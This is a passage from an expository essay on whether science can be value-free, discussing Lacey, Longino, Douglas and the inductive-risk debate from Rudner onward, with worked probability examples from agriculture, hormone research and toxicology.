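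Menon and Stegenga see a drawback in the strategy. A government can do little with a list of possible outcomes and no indication of which are likely, so somebody has to decide how precise the answer must be. They count this decision as external to inference, along with budgets and research ethics, because people would disagree about it even before they saw any evidence. That is a fair reason, but it means that choosing a question includes choosing how precise an answer to require, as well as choosing a topic. If a government asks whether a pollutant causes cancer, and scientists reply that current evidence does not rule it out, they have given a secure answer to a different question. Betz must assume that most questions people care about have a closely related question whose answer is nearly certain and still useful.

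Menon and Stegenga assume less, because they grant that complete freedom from values is unattainable and perhaps undesirable. They still want scientists to act *as if* science should be value-free, and they defend this with an analogy. A friend has buried treasure in a desert, at the reachable point closest to a giant red rock. The rock is covered in snakes and surrounded by a crevasse, so nobody could or would want to reach it, but the way to find the treasure is to walk toward the rock. Scientists are in a similar position, since they cannot tell in advance how much of the influence of values they can remove. Before Ronald Fisher introduced randomised experiments, for instance, researchers had hardly conceived of some of the biases that randomisation prevents.

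The advice is good only if researchers recognise the point at which removing more values would cost too much, harm people or make the results useless. Recognising that point takes a value judgment, which Menon and Stegenga again place outside inference. They also accept that the order in which scientists remove values may affect how close they come to value-free science.

Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, asks scientists to minimise non-epistemic values, without excluding them, when they accept or reject claims. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, defends a ban on using such values to justify hypotheses. He argues that anyone who rejects the ban must accept as legitimate some of the practices that have left many published findings impossible to replicate, including bias in favour of funders.

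### Where the line falls

Every one of these defences must distinguish choosing a question from assessing its answer. *Inductive risk* applies the ideal only to "genuinely scientific choices", which presupposes that one can identify them. Kitcher objected that scientists go back and forth between the two activities throughout a project. The defender can answer that the distinction is between kinds of reason and need not be between periods of time. A newspaper editor may commission a story because she dislikes the mayor, and an hour later strike out a false accusation against him. The two jobs remain different even if she switches between them all day. Her dislike could make her a worse checker, which is a good reason to have a colleague check the story as well.

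The line between choosing a question and influencing its answer is harder to draw when one decision does both. The researchers with the insensitive mice could say that they had merely chosen a narrow question, whether the substances affect that strain. Their answer was no, and it was correct. Described like this, their values influenced only the question, which the value-free ideal permits. Their only fault was to present the result as an answer to the question everyone else cared about, whether the substances act like oestrogen. Letting values choose the question is therefore harmless only if people who use the answer know exactly which question it answers. Scientists can state the question precisely in their paper, but a regulator or a journalist may read only the conclusion.

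## Lacey: values in the choice of research strategy

The philosopher Hugh Lacey writes about choices that are harder to notice than the choice of mouse strain in the oestrogen study, because nearly everyone in a field makes them the same way. Before scientists can test a theory, they must decide what kinds of theory they will consider and what kinds of data they will collect. Lacey calls these constraints a strategy. He thinks social values may properly influence which strategy scientists adopt, but should play no part in judging whether a theory is established.

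### The moments of scientific activity

Lacey divides science into "moments", which are kinds of decision and need not come in a fixed order. *Values and the Conduct of Science* (1999) has two, adopting a strategy and then choosing among the theories that fit it. *Existe uma distinção relevante entre valores cognitivos e sociais?*, a later article in Portuguese, adds a third, the application of scientific knowledge. In Meckien's *Hugh Lacey's Model to Analyze the Relationship between Values and Scientific Endeavor* (2014), an interview on a Brazilian institute's website, Lacey lists five: adopting a research strategy (M1), undertaking the research (M2), evaluating theories and hypotheses (M3), disseminating results (M4) and applying the knowledge (M5). Social and ethical values can properly play a role in every moment except M3, where scientists should consult only the data and the epistemic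 values, which Lacey calls cognitive values.

The longer lists divide the work more finely but don't change the main claim. *Far from Value-Free* (Chau 2015), a dissertation that defends Lacey's approach, shows how scientists can go back and forth among the moments. A team about to apply a theory may notice a serious risk and return to M2 to test the theory more rigorously. If a strategy keeps producing theories that fail at M3, its users have reason to return to M1 and try another. Lacey is therefore separating kinds of reason rather than periods of time, as defenders of the value-free ideal also do.

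### Impartiality, neutrality and autonomy

People who call science value-free may mean any of three things, which Lacey defines in the *Conclusion* of his 1999 book *Is Science Value Free?*

- **Impartiality:** scientists accept a theory of some domain if and only if it has the epistemic values to a high degree, given appropriate data and the most rigorous standards available.
- **Neutrality:** whatever viable set of values people hold, they can find impartially accepted theories to apply in furthering it.
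- **Autonomy:** scientists and their institutions pursue impartiality and neutrality without direction from outside values.

Lacey keeps impartiality in full. He also keeps neutrality, but as an aim that science now falls well short of. In the Meckien interview he adds that the body of knowledge as a whole should serve all value outlooks more or less equally, and he thinks agricultural research serves agribusiness far better than it serves poor farmers' movements. He defends only a limited version of autonomy. Scientists depend on outsiders for money, so they have to allow outside influence without allowing interference, which he admits is difficult. Chau rejects autonomy altogether because, as Kitcher also argued, scientists need values to choose which truths to pursue. *The model of interactions between scientific activities and values* (2014), a later statement of Lacey's model, adds a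 fourth ideal, comprehensiveness.

Some philosophers count Lacey as a defender of value-free science because he insists on impartiality. *Lacey's Concept of Value-Free Science* calls him one of its main supporters, and Hicks (2014), in *A New Direction for Science and Values*, places him among those who keep ethical and political values out of the standards for accepting hypotheses. Chau thinks it is a mistake to call Lacey a supporter of value-free science, since he wants these values to shape almost every part of research except the acceptance of hypotheses.

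The disagreement comes partly from the view Lacey attacked. His 1999 article describes a "no-values" principle under which moral and social values may not influence which theories scientists accept or set the direction of fundamental research. Lacey accepts the first restriction and rejects the second. Hoyningen-Huene and most other defenders of the value-free ideal never held the second, so they agree with Lacey more than his criticisms suggest. Unlike them, he thinks values influence the methods of research as well as its topics.

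### What a strategy fixes

Lacey takes the idea of a strategy from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists normally work within a shared framework, or paradigm. Lacey (2006) explains in *The Social Location Of Scientific Practices* that a strategy limits the theories scientists will entertain, including the vocabulary they state them in, and selects the data those theories have to fit. Aristotelian physicists explained things by their purposes and described them as people perceive them. Galileo and his successors allowed only mathematical and mechanical terms, so they sought measurements as their data.

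Scientists cannot choose a strategy by epistemic values alone. If a funder tells a team to find an accurate, consistent and powerful theory of maize, the team still does not know whether to sequence the plant's genes or to visit a farm. Scientists can compare theories for accuracy only after they know which data the theories must fit. Lacey does place one epistemic condition on strategies, which he calls fruitfulness. Scientists working under a strategy must keep finding theories that pass an impartial evaluation. Kuhn thought that this was enough, and that scientists should work under one fruitful strategy until they reached its limits. Lacey replies that two strategies may both be fruitful. Scientists then need another reason to prefer one, and he thinks it is rational to choose the strategy whose results they expect to be useful for the life and society they value.

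### Leaving out the setting

Most modern scientists use what Lacey first called materialist strategies and, in *A View of Scientific Methodology as a Source of Ignorance* (2020), calls decontextualizing strategies. They explain things by their underlying structures, the processes those structures undergo and the laws that govern them. Their data are mostly quantities from instruments and experiments. They leave out what people use a thing for, who owns it and often its ecological surroundings. This can be the right choice. In *The Constitutive Values of Science* (1997), Lacey says that a physicist best explains an arrow's flight by ignoring its human context, but that understanding why an archer aimed it at a particular target requires that context.

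Lacey argues that these strategies have a near monopoly because they and a particular way of valuing control over nature reinforce each other. Every farmer wants some control over nature, but in the modern outlook Lacey describes, people value control for its own sake and do not systematically subordinate it to other social values. They look for technological solutions wherever possible, presume that new technologies are legitimate, and treat side effects largely as an afterthought. They want to know what they can make things do, and decontextualizing research is a good way to find out. The resulting technology makes the outlook seem natural and provides instruments for further research.

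The explanation is more convincing for agriculture than for astronomy, since nobody studies distant galaxies in order to control them. Lacey grants in his 1997 article that scientists can adopt these strategies out of intellectual interest, but points out that this is no reason to exclude others. Critics have still complained that he neglects basic science, and he answers them in *Roles For Values In Scientific Activities* (2018). The link to control better explains why companies and governments pay for such research than why a curious physicist enjoys it.

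Lacey treats the modern valuation of control as more than a preference because it rests on several assumptions, most of which he thinks can be investigated empirically. One is that technology can solve nearly every problem, including those that earlier technology caused. Another is that people have no significant prospect of living by an outlook that gives control a smaller place. If several of these assumptions were false, the rational case for valuing control in this way would collapse, and so would much of the case for using decontextualizing strategies almost exclusively.

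### Two ways to study a maize field

Lacey's main example is farming, where he contrasts two questions. The first is how to maximise the production of a crop under conditions that farmers can reproduce widely. The second is how to grow a crop so that everyone in the region gets a balanced diet, local people have more say over their lives, and the environment is sustained. Scientists can investigate both systematically, but Lacey thinks the two questions need different strategies.

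When caterpillars are damaging a maize field, a biotechnologist can ask whether maize plants will produce a toxin that kills the insects if she inserts a gene from the bacterium Bt into the plants' genome. In *Investigating the environmental risks of transgenic crops*, Lacey uses the claim that they will as an example of a well-supported claim. The biotechnologist can then measure the toxin, count the dead caterpillars and compare yields at different levels of water and fertiliser. She can also test for some dangers, such as harm to animals that eat the maize. She hopes that other researchers will get the same results elsewhere.

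The geneticist's categories do not cover all the seed's possible effects. The seed is also a commercial product, often under intellectual property rights that restrict what farmers may do with it. Lacey wants to know whether its spread would displace small farmers, give a few corporations control of more of the food supply, or leave hunger unchanged. The geneticist's data include nothing about who owns the seed or who eats the crop. She may care about these matters, but studying them would require a different kind of research.

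An agroecologist, who studies a farm as an ecosystem that includes the people working it, could start by asking why there are so many caterpillars. Lacey quotes the field's generalisations that pests tend to be less of a problem where farmers mix and rotate their crops, and where small, scattered fields adjoin uncultivated land that can shelter the pests' natural enemies. To test such a claim, the agroecologist can compare pest counts and yields in mixed and single-crop fields. She also relies on local farmers, who have the skill to monitor many small details over time, and she records what they notice in the farmers' own categories. In an experiment, she changes one thing on a working farm and watches how the whole system responds. Since farms differ, she does not expect every result to hold everywhere.

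She assesses the farm by four standards: whether it stays productive, whether its natural resources and biodiversity survive, whether the community is well organised and less poor, and whether local people keep their traditions and gain power over their own development. Her theories have limits too. According to a passage Lacey quotes, agroecologists cannot yet predict which elements of biodiversity a farmer should keep, add or remove to improve natural pest control.

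Both researchers may be right. The modified maize may kill caterpillars, and mixed planting may keep their numbers down. The two bodies of theory do not contradict each other, but farmers mostly cannot realise both sets of possibilities in the same field. Agroecologists also use what biotechnologists and chemists have learned, for example about soil nutrients and microorganisms.

Counting pests in two kinds of field can fairly be described as ordinary ecology, with a new question but not a new strategy. Lacey's case is stronger for the social standards, since nobody can describe poverty or local power in terms of genes and chemicals. But researchers can define poverty and "empowerment" in several ways, and somebody has to weigh a better harvest against a weaker tradition. Lacey says that agroecologists often leave that balance to the community. The researchers can report each measure impartially,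 but a verdict that one farm is better overall will depend on how the measures are weighted.

### Why acceptance must stay impartial

Lacey has several reasons for excluding values from the final judgment, even though they may determine what scientists look for and how they look. The maize produces the toxin whether or not anyone approves of patents on seed, and a critic of the seed companies has to accept this. Chau recalls the Lysenko affair in the Soviet Union, in which political values backed by state power settled which theories counted as knowledge.

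Impartiality also lets evidence count against a choice of strategy. A strategy is fruitful only if its users find theories that deserve acceptance. If agroecologists could accept a theory because it would help small farmers, or biotechnologists could accept one because it was profitable, their strategies could never fail. Lacey's political criticism also depends on impartiality, because he wants to say that biotechnologists have real knowledge and that society pays for too little knowledge of other kinds.

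Lacey does allow values to influence whether scientists *endorse* a claim, which means judging the evidence strong enough to act on, considering what would happen if the claim were false. He distinguishes this from accepting a theory, which means treating it as settled knowledge that further research would only refine. He treats most claims about crop safety as matters for endorsement, because scientists can seldom settle them in the time available. He uses this distinction to deal with inductive risk. It works only if scientists can tell epistemic values from social ones, which Longino disputes.

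### When only one strategy has funding

Lacey's separation of the moments is harder to defend when all the money goes to one strategy. Scientists may judge the available theories fairly, but some possible rivals will never have been developed. Hicks cites the philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik, who argued that the way scientists generate hypotheses often deeply influences how they evaluate them.

A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose there are three theories about the caterpillars: ordinary maize suffers heavy damage however farmers plant it, it does so only on poor soil, or it does so only when it grows without other crops. Give them starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A survey then finds heavy damage on good and poor soil alike, which has a probability of 0.8 on the first theory and 0.1 on the second. A team that has never thought of the third theory will compute the probability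 of the first as

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93.

But every field in the survey grew maize alone, so the third theory predicts the result as well as the first does. A team that includes it will get

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68.

More surveys of the same kind would bring the first team close to certainty, while the second team's confidence could never rise above about 0.71. Neither team used values in its reasoning. The first team is overconfident because nobody funded research on mixed fields.

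Lacey sees the problem, though he does not use probabilities here. In an appendix to his 1999 article, he says that a lack of competitors does not by itself show that scientists have accepted a theory impartially. The competitors may be missing because of who has power rather than because they are bad theories. He tells scientists to ask whether they have gathered enough kinds of data and developed enough rivals to give the theory serious competition. He also warns against overgeneralising. Scientists accept a theory *of a domain*, so the first team may accept its theory for maize grown alone but has no grounds to extend it to mixed fields.

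Under Lacey's rule, scientists may reject a theory only when they have accepted another that is inconsistent with it, so they usually cannot rule out a rival that nobody has developed. The rule protects narrow findings, such as the discovery that the inserted gene produces the toxin, but not the claim that the world cannot feed itself without genetically modified crops. That claim compares the crops with every alternative, so biotechnologists cannot support it by studying only modified crops. *Assessing The Value Of Transgenic Crops* (2002) identifies the claim as a key premise in a common argument for the crops and notes that supporters of agroecology deny it has good empirical support.

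Lacey's remedy is for society to fund several strategies. He wants researchers with different values, so that people with any viable outlook can find results they can use. Research under other strategies would also test the assumptions behind the modern valuation of control. Lacey finds it ironic that the best evidence for using materialist strategies almost exclusively could come only from scientists who tried other strategies.

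Pursuing several strategies reduces the problem but cannot remove it. There isn't enough money to pursue every possible strategy, so some research that people need will not be done, and Lacey acknowledges that a strategy's supporters would rather spend money elsewhere than on testing its limits. Someone also has to decide when a theory has faced enough rivals. This is a judgment about evidence, but in practice it depends on earlier funding decisions. Acceptance can be impartial under a single strategy, then, provided scientists limit their claims to what they have compared.

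### Whether control-oriented strategies simply work better

One objection to funding many strategies is that decontextualizing research has been far more successful than any other kind. Researchers using it discovered the bacterial and viral causes of disease, and Lacey himself largely credits it with the innovations that now produce more than enough food for everyone. On this view, funders give decontextualizing research more money than agroecology because it has achieved more.

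Lacey agrees that such research has been extraordinarily fruitful and does not want other strategies to replace it, but he denies that its success justifies a monopoly. Scientists using it have been very good at finding out what things can do when people control them, but research on plant genes cannot explain why hunger persists when there is enough food. The competition between strategies has also been unequal. In his 1997 article, Lacey considers the argument that scientists use the materialist strategy because it is "the only game in town", and replies that the others may never have had the conditions they needed to develop.

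The reply explains why agroecologists might have few results, but it is not evidence that they would succeed with more money. Lacey concedes that the evidence that agroecology could feed everyone is "less than compelling". He says agroecology may have reached its limits, or it may have received too little research. He proposes to find out by developing it in places where people are hungry and rural workers are available. This proposal requires only the more modest claim that agroecology must be one of the methods used if people who are now hungry are to eat.

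Kitcher and the philosopher David Magnus are less sympathetic to opponents of modified crops. Magnus accuses some campaigners of exaggerating scientific uncertainty about a technology that mainstream scientists consider mostly safe. Kitcher says that the opposition is largely European and that many who speak for the world's poor are impatient with it. Lacey answers that the critics he has in mind belong mainly to farmers' movements in poor countries such as Brazil, where he works with them. He also disputes that there is a scientific consensus on safety. His argument about strategies does not depend on that dispute, because a person can believe the approved crops are safe to eat and still think researchers have not properly compared them with other ways of farming.

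Lacey says scientists should give up a strategy that fails after "extended and appropriately supported efforts", but he does not say how long the efforts should last or how much support is appropriate. So when research in agroecology gives disappointing results, its defenders can always blame a lack of money, and funders can cite the same results as a reason to reduce its funding.

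## Longino: social values in questions and background assumptions

Lacey's rule for accepting theories works only if scientists can tell epistemic values from social ones. Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, doubts that they always can. She first drew a similar distinction between constitutive values, which come from the goals of science, and contextual values, which come from outside it. Constitutive values, such as accuracy and simplicity, give scientists their rules of good practice. In her 1990 book *Science as Social Knowledge*, Longino argued that contextual values can influence what scientists conclude even when they follow these rules. By 1996 she also doubted that the constitutive values were purely epistemic.

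### Five routes into research

The book lists five ways in which contextual values can shape research:

- They can affect scientific practices, for instance when a company makes its scientists keep results secret.
- They can determine which questions scientists ask about a phenomenon and which they ignore.
- They can affect how scientists describe their data and which data they select.
- They can lie behind the assumptions that scientists use to draw conclusions in a particular area.
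- They can lie behind broad assumptions that set the character of research in a whole field, much as Lacey's strategies do.

Defenders of the value-free ideal already allowed values to influence the choice of questions, and Longino agrees that scientists need values for this. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, she says that truth alone cannot direct research, because scientists always look for particular kinds of truth. For example, some biologists study how an organism develops and others study the history of its lineage, depending on what they want to know and why.

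The defenders also knew that secrecy and similar practices could damage science, and they wanted scientists to resist them. They would have called value-laden data or assumptions a bias that careful methods should remove. Longino denies that any method is guaranteed to remove it.

### From data to hypothesis

Longino's argument starts from a gap between data and theories. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), she points out that data may consist of correlations while the hypothesis is that one thing causes another. The causal claim can't be deduced from the correlations. Scientists have to add a background assumption that connects the two, and people with different assumptions can take the same data as evidence for different hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suspect whose fingerprints are on the murder weapon. The fingerprints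 are much weaker evidence of guilt if he might have used the weapon as a kitchen knife.

Longino thinks observation and experiment provide the firmest grounds for judging a theory, but that background assumptions determine what the observations are evidence for. She calls her view contextual empiricism because these assumptions are the context in which evidence is interpreted. Scientists seldom state them, so a social value can influence a conclusion without anyone noticing. But not every assumption has a social value behind it. For example, hardly anyone has a political interest in astronomers' assumption that a telescope does not distort the light it receives.

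### How a question limits its answers

Several of Longino's cases in the 1990 book concern hormones and behaviour. In one line of research, psychologists studied girls with a medical condition that had exposed them before birth to unusually high levels of androgens, hormones that boys normally have more of. The psychologists reported that these girls were more often tomboys than other girls, and concluded that androgens in the womb affect the brain and so, years later, behaviour.

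The researchers were in effect asking how hormones make boys and girls behave differently. Because this question assumes that hormones are the cause, a researcher can answer it by naming a hormone, a dose and a stage of pregnancy. She cannot answer that the parents, who usually knew about the condition, treated their daughter differently, or that the girl had her own reasons for climbing trees. According to the publisher's summary of *Science as Social Knowledge* on the Diversity Reading List, Longino argues that this research involves assumptions about human action and agency as well as gender.

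The word "tomboy" adds the assumption that active play is masculine, so a girl who enjoys it needs explaining. A researcher who asked instead why some children spend more time than others in rough outdoor play might still find that hormones matter, but she could also find that brothers, gardens or parents do.

The psychologists had scientific reasons for suspecting hormones, since experiments on rodents had shown that hormones around birth affect later mating behaviour. But to extend this result to children, they had to assume that human behaviour develops in a similar way.

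Longino does not use probabilities here, but the calculation for the water pollutant shows how much an assumption can matter. Suppose two researchers think it as likely as not that androgens directly cause the girls' active play, and that if they do, the chance of the psychologists' finding is 0.9. One researcher assumes that parents have little influence, so she puts the chance of the same finding without a direct hormonal effect at 0.1. For her, the finding raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9. Her colleague thinks that parents' expectations could easily have produced the finding and puts that chance at 0.6. For him, the probability rises only to

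(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6.

Neither researcher has included a wish in the formula. Longino argues that background knowledge is never complete, so researchers fill the gaps with assumptions. They may find an assumption natural because it matches what their society expects of girls.

### Whether scientists can test their assumptions

Many background assumptions, though, are factual claims that scientists can test. Observers who did not know which girls had the condition could record how they played, and researchers could measure how the parents responded. Later researchers ran tests of this kind, and girls with the condition still tended to prefer boys' toys. If evidence can settle an assumption, scientists do not need values for that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Norton argues more broadly that facts, not value judgments, justify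 inferences from evidence, and he doubts that evidence generally leaves the choice of theory open.

One can reply that every test needs assumptions of its own. For example, the researchers who studied toys had to assume that a child's choice of toys in a playroom is evidence of how she behaves elsewhere. This supports Longino's claim that no method can guarantee freedom from social values, but it does not show that social values determine which assumptions scientists adopt. For many assumptions, they probably do not.

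The objection therefore succeeds wherever somebody has noticed an assumption and tested it. But scientists have little reason to spend money testing what everyone in their field believes. Choosing which assumptions to test is part of setting the research agenda, so the values that guide the agenda also help determine which assumptions stay untested.

### A rival list of virtues

Even after such tests, more than one theory may fit the data. Philosophers have often said that scientists should then choose by other epistemic values. Kuhn's well-known list is accuracy, consistency (both within a theory and with accepted theories in other fields), simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness (leading to new findings).

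In her 1996 essay, Longino compared Kuhn's list with six qualities that she found in feminist writing about science. Accuracy, which she calls empirical adequacy, is on both lists. The other five are:

- **Novelty:** the theory departs from accepted theories or covers something scientists have neglected.
- **Ontological heterogeneity:** it treats different kinds of thing as equally real, and not as imperfect versions of one standard kind.
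- **Mutuality of interaction:** it explains events by several factors that influence one another, not by one that controls the rest.
- **Applicability to human needs:** it can help people, for instance by reducing hunger or improving health.
- **Diffusion of power:** people can use it or take part in the research without rare expertise or expensive equipment.

Longino argues that Kuhn's criteria can have political effects too, so we can't simply call his list scientific and the feminist one political. Her clearest example is the economics of the household. Standard models treat a family as one decision-maker, its head, and assume that everyone else in it has the same interests. A model that gives each member separate interests is more complicated. If both fit the data equally well, an economist who values simplicity will choose the standard model. She then cannot ask whether a welfare payment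 helps the wife as much as the husband, because her model treats their interests as the same.

Longino says that simplicity can rule out the complicated model only if simpler theories are more likely to be true, which depends on whether the world is simple. Consistency with accepted theories raises a similar problem. It is a good guide to truth if those theories are true, but if they leave out women, a new theory that agrees with them may repeat the omission. Biologists have described the sperm as active and the egg as passive, but by using models in which the two interact, they have found that the egg contributes a good deal to fertilisation.

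A criterion can have political effects and still be a good guide to truth, so these examples do not show that simplicity is never epistemic. Longino also concentrates on one sense of simplicity, in which a simpler theory has fewer kinds of thing in it. The agronomist preferred a straight line to a wavy curve for a different reason, which was that a curve that follows every chance variation in the data may predict the next harvest badly. Longino allows that scientists can have good reasons to use Kuhn's criteria in particular contexts, but she rejects any list of criteria that are supposed to count as epistemic everywhere.

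Longino also says that applicability and diffusion of power matter more for choosing which theories to work on than for judging whether they are plausible. A defender of the value-free ideal can accept both as reasons for choosing a project. The dispute is over qualities such as simplicity and heterogeneity, which people may use both to choose a project and to judge its results.

### Four conditions for criticism

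If scientists cannot avoid assumptions, and some assumptions reflect social values, science might seem to be a matter of opinion. Levisohn (2001) quotes Longino's own statement of the worry, that it is unclear what protects the choice of theory from "subjective elements" in background assumptions. Her answer is criticism by people who do not share them. For this to work, a scientific community must meet four conditions:

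- It has recognised forums, such as journals and conferences, where people can criticise evidence, methods and reasoning.
- Its members change their beliefs over time in response to criticism, and do not merely tolerate it.
- It has public standards that critics can appeal to, and that people can criticise in turn.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that they do not reach agreement through political or economic power or by excluding dissenters.

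Longino calls equal authority "tempered" equality, and Thompson, in *The Deep Sociality of Science*, describes it as equality among qualified practitioners. It does not mean that everyone's opinion counts the same on every subject.

In the hormone case, a critic could publish an article about the influence of parents. The psychologists would have to answer it, because they too accept that a causal claim must rule out other explanations. They could not dismiss her for being a feminist. If the hormonal explanation survived this and other criticism, that community would be justified in accepting it, whatever first attracted the psychologists to it.

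Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, argues that Longino's account depends on a form of political liberalism, even though she defends it mainly as a way to gain knowledge. He points out that any account of good reasoning excludes some people from authority. For example, people who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 resented institutions for preferring randomised trials. Open criticism can still be a good way to find mistakes even if it is also a liberal ideal, but someone who rejects that ideal will need evidence that communities following it learn more.

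### Questions nobody asked

An unasked question leaves critics no data or reasoning to examine. In one summary of her view, Longino says criticism should address the assumptions involved in observing, reasoning, finding a hypothesis plausible and applying a method to a problem. Economists could examine all of these assumptions in every published study of household income and still never ask how husbands and wives divide the money.

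Longino's conditions allow a critic to raise the missing question, because she counts the aims of research among the public standards that people may criticise, but someone has to think of the question first. She acknowledges that assumptions shared by a whole community escape criticism, and may grow stronger because they seem to have survived it. The same could happen to a choice of topics if most scientists took their questions from a few similar AI systems. Longino recommends seeking criticism from other communities, but admits that the people who could offer it may be too far away in space or time.

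Since the 1970s, feminists in physical anthropology and the study of primate behaviour have drawn their colleagues' attention to new phenomena and data. Longino thinks their values improved the science by leading them to do different research.

She recommends the same approach when a well-supported theory would harm some group. The harm is a reason to develop an alternative that fits the evidence equally well, though not a direct reason to reject the theory. For example, someone committed to racial equality could respond to a genetic explanation of racial differences in IQ scores by exploring the psychologist Claude Steele's theory, which attributes the differences to anxiety about performance.

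Longino thinks this advice is good whether or not a single theory can describe the world. If none can, the new research reveals something that the old approach missed. For example, geneticists who hold the environment constant to study how genes affect development learn nothing about the environment's effects, and researchers who hold genes constant learn nothing about the effects of genes. If only one theory is correct, scientists still have no reason to believe it until they have tested it against the alternatives.

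A defender of the value-free ideal can accept much of this, but would be less comfortable with Longino's further claim. She argues that some approaches to human behaviour divide up the possible causes so differently that we cannot meaningfully compare how well they fit the data. If so, we could not use evidence to choose between them, although evidence could still count against claims within each approach.

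Following this advice also takes money. Longino says that developing an alternative takes time, effort and resources, but her four conditions concern how scientists treat criticism, not how funders divide their budgets. A community could give a critic a fair hearing, agree that her question is good, and still leave it unstudied because nobody will pay for the research.

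## Douglas: where values may act as reasons and where they may not

Longino's four conditions describe how a scientific community should handle criticism. Douglas objects that such conditions give an individual scientist no standard for a good argument, and she proposes one. Under her rule, a scientist may treat her values as reasons to choose a project but not as reasons to accept a claim. When she judges a claim, her moral and political values may affect only how much evidence she demands. This last part comes from an argument about the consequences of mistakes that philosophers have debated since the 1950s.

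### Rudner's argument

In the early 1950s, people argued that science cannot be value-free because scientists need values to choose their problems. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought this argument was too weak, since opponents could reply that scientists choose their problems before the scientific work begins. He wanted to show that scientists make value judgments in the work itself.

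Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Hempel called the danger of such mistakes inductive risk.

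Suppose toxicologists give a water pollutant to a group of rats and calculate an average damage score. The score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 if the pollutant is harmless and on 2 if it is harmful. The toxicologists will call the pollutant harmful if the score is above some threshold.

| Threshold | Chance of calling a harmless pollutant harmful | Chance of calling a harmful pollutant safe |
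|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.645 | 5.0% | 36.1% |

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. The toxicologists could lower both by using four times as many rats, which would halve the standard deviation. A threshold of 1 would then give an error rate of about 2 per cent in each direction, but the study would cost far more.

To choose a threshold, someone has to compare the two mistakes. Suppose the pollutant is as likely to be harmful as not, and that missing a poison is ten times as bad as banning a harmless substance. If a needless ban costs 1, the expected cost with a threshold of 0.5 is

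0.5 × 0.309 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.067 × 10 ≈ 0.49,

while a threshold of 1.645 gives about 1.83. If the needless ban is ten times as bad, the higher threshold is better, at 0.43 against 1.58.

Many researchers would use 1.645 out of habit, because the convention is to accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect that does not exist. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual figures. A toxicologist who follows the convention here runs a 36 per cent risk of missing a harmful pollutant, whether or not she has thought about it.

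### Jeffrey: report probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate monkeys. Both can use the same estimate of how likely it is to be safe, even though no single decision to accept it would suit them both.

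The proposal works well in the rat study because the toxicologists can write one report for regulators with different priorities. If the pollutant had a 50 per cent chance of being harmful before the study, a score of 0.8 lowers that to about 40 per cent. A regulator who thinks a missed poison is ten times as bad as a needless ban should restrict the pollutant at any probability above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. One who thinks a needless ban is ten times as bad as a missed poison should wait until the probability passes about 91 per cent.

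Rudner had anticipated this objection. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 40 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 40 per cent. Jeffrey answered that accepting this hypothesis is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other. He admitted that his own view faced great, possibly fatal, difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving the probability of each.

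Douglas sides with Rudner and argues that the problem can arise as early as when scientists classify their data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, an environmental contaminant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer the rats had. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to classify it. Calling the doubtful slides benign will make dioxin look safer and may lead to regulation that is too weak, while calling them malignant may lead to regulation that is needlessly strict.

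The pathologists could instead report how uncertain they are. Douglas replies that scientists often can't estimate this precisely, and that any estimate may be wrong, so somebody must decide whether it is good enough. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, deny that this leads to an endless series of such decisions. They argue that a well-run study gives fairly precise limits for random error, and that researchers can look for other errors by repeating the study or using different methods. The pathologists could report the cancer rate twice, counting every doubtful slide first as malignant and then as benign. A regulator would learn more from both figures than from one, but the method would help less if the pathologists also disagreed about which slides were doubtful.

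### Levi: believing and acting

Isaac Levi objected in 1960 that Rudner had confused deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. Levi argued that Rudner's conclusion follows only if accepting a hypothesis as true is the same as choosing to act on it for some purpose, and Uygun Tunç and Tunç endorse this analysis. Levi thought that scientists could decide what to believe by following shared "canons of inference", which require every scientist to respond to the same evidence in the same way, whatever the practical consequences.

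Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. Emergency-room doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is worse. Courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting more innocent ones. A toxicologist who tells a regulator that a pollutant is safe also knows that people may be hurt if she is wrong. Douglas sees only two ways to excuse her from thinking about that harm. One is to hold that truth outweighs every other good, but societies put other goods first when they restrict experiments on humans and cancel expensive research projects. The other is to give the duty to an overseer, who would have to follow every decision in the laboratory and have the power to change it. Douglas expects scientists would resent the overseer and think less about the consequences themselves.

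Levi's distinction still holds despite this reply, because a toxicologist can privately believe that a pollutant is harmless even if she considers the evidence too weak to assure the public of it. But she still has to write a report, which Uygun Tunç and Tunç think must be honest about her methods and not overclaim. They think weighing the social stakes is a matter for policy. This division of labour suits readers who can interpret the evidence themselves. Douglas points out that policy makers rarely can, which is why they ask scientists what the data mean.

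### Direct and indirect roles

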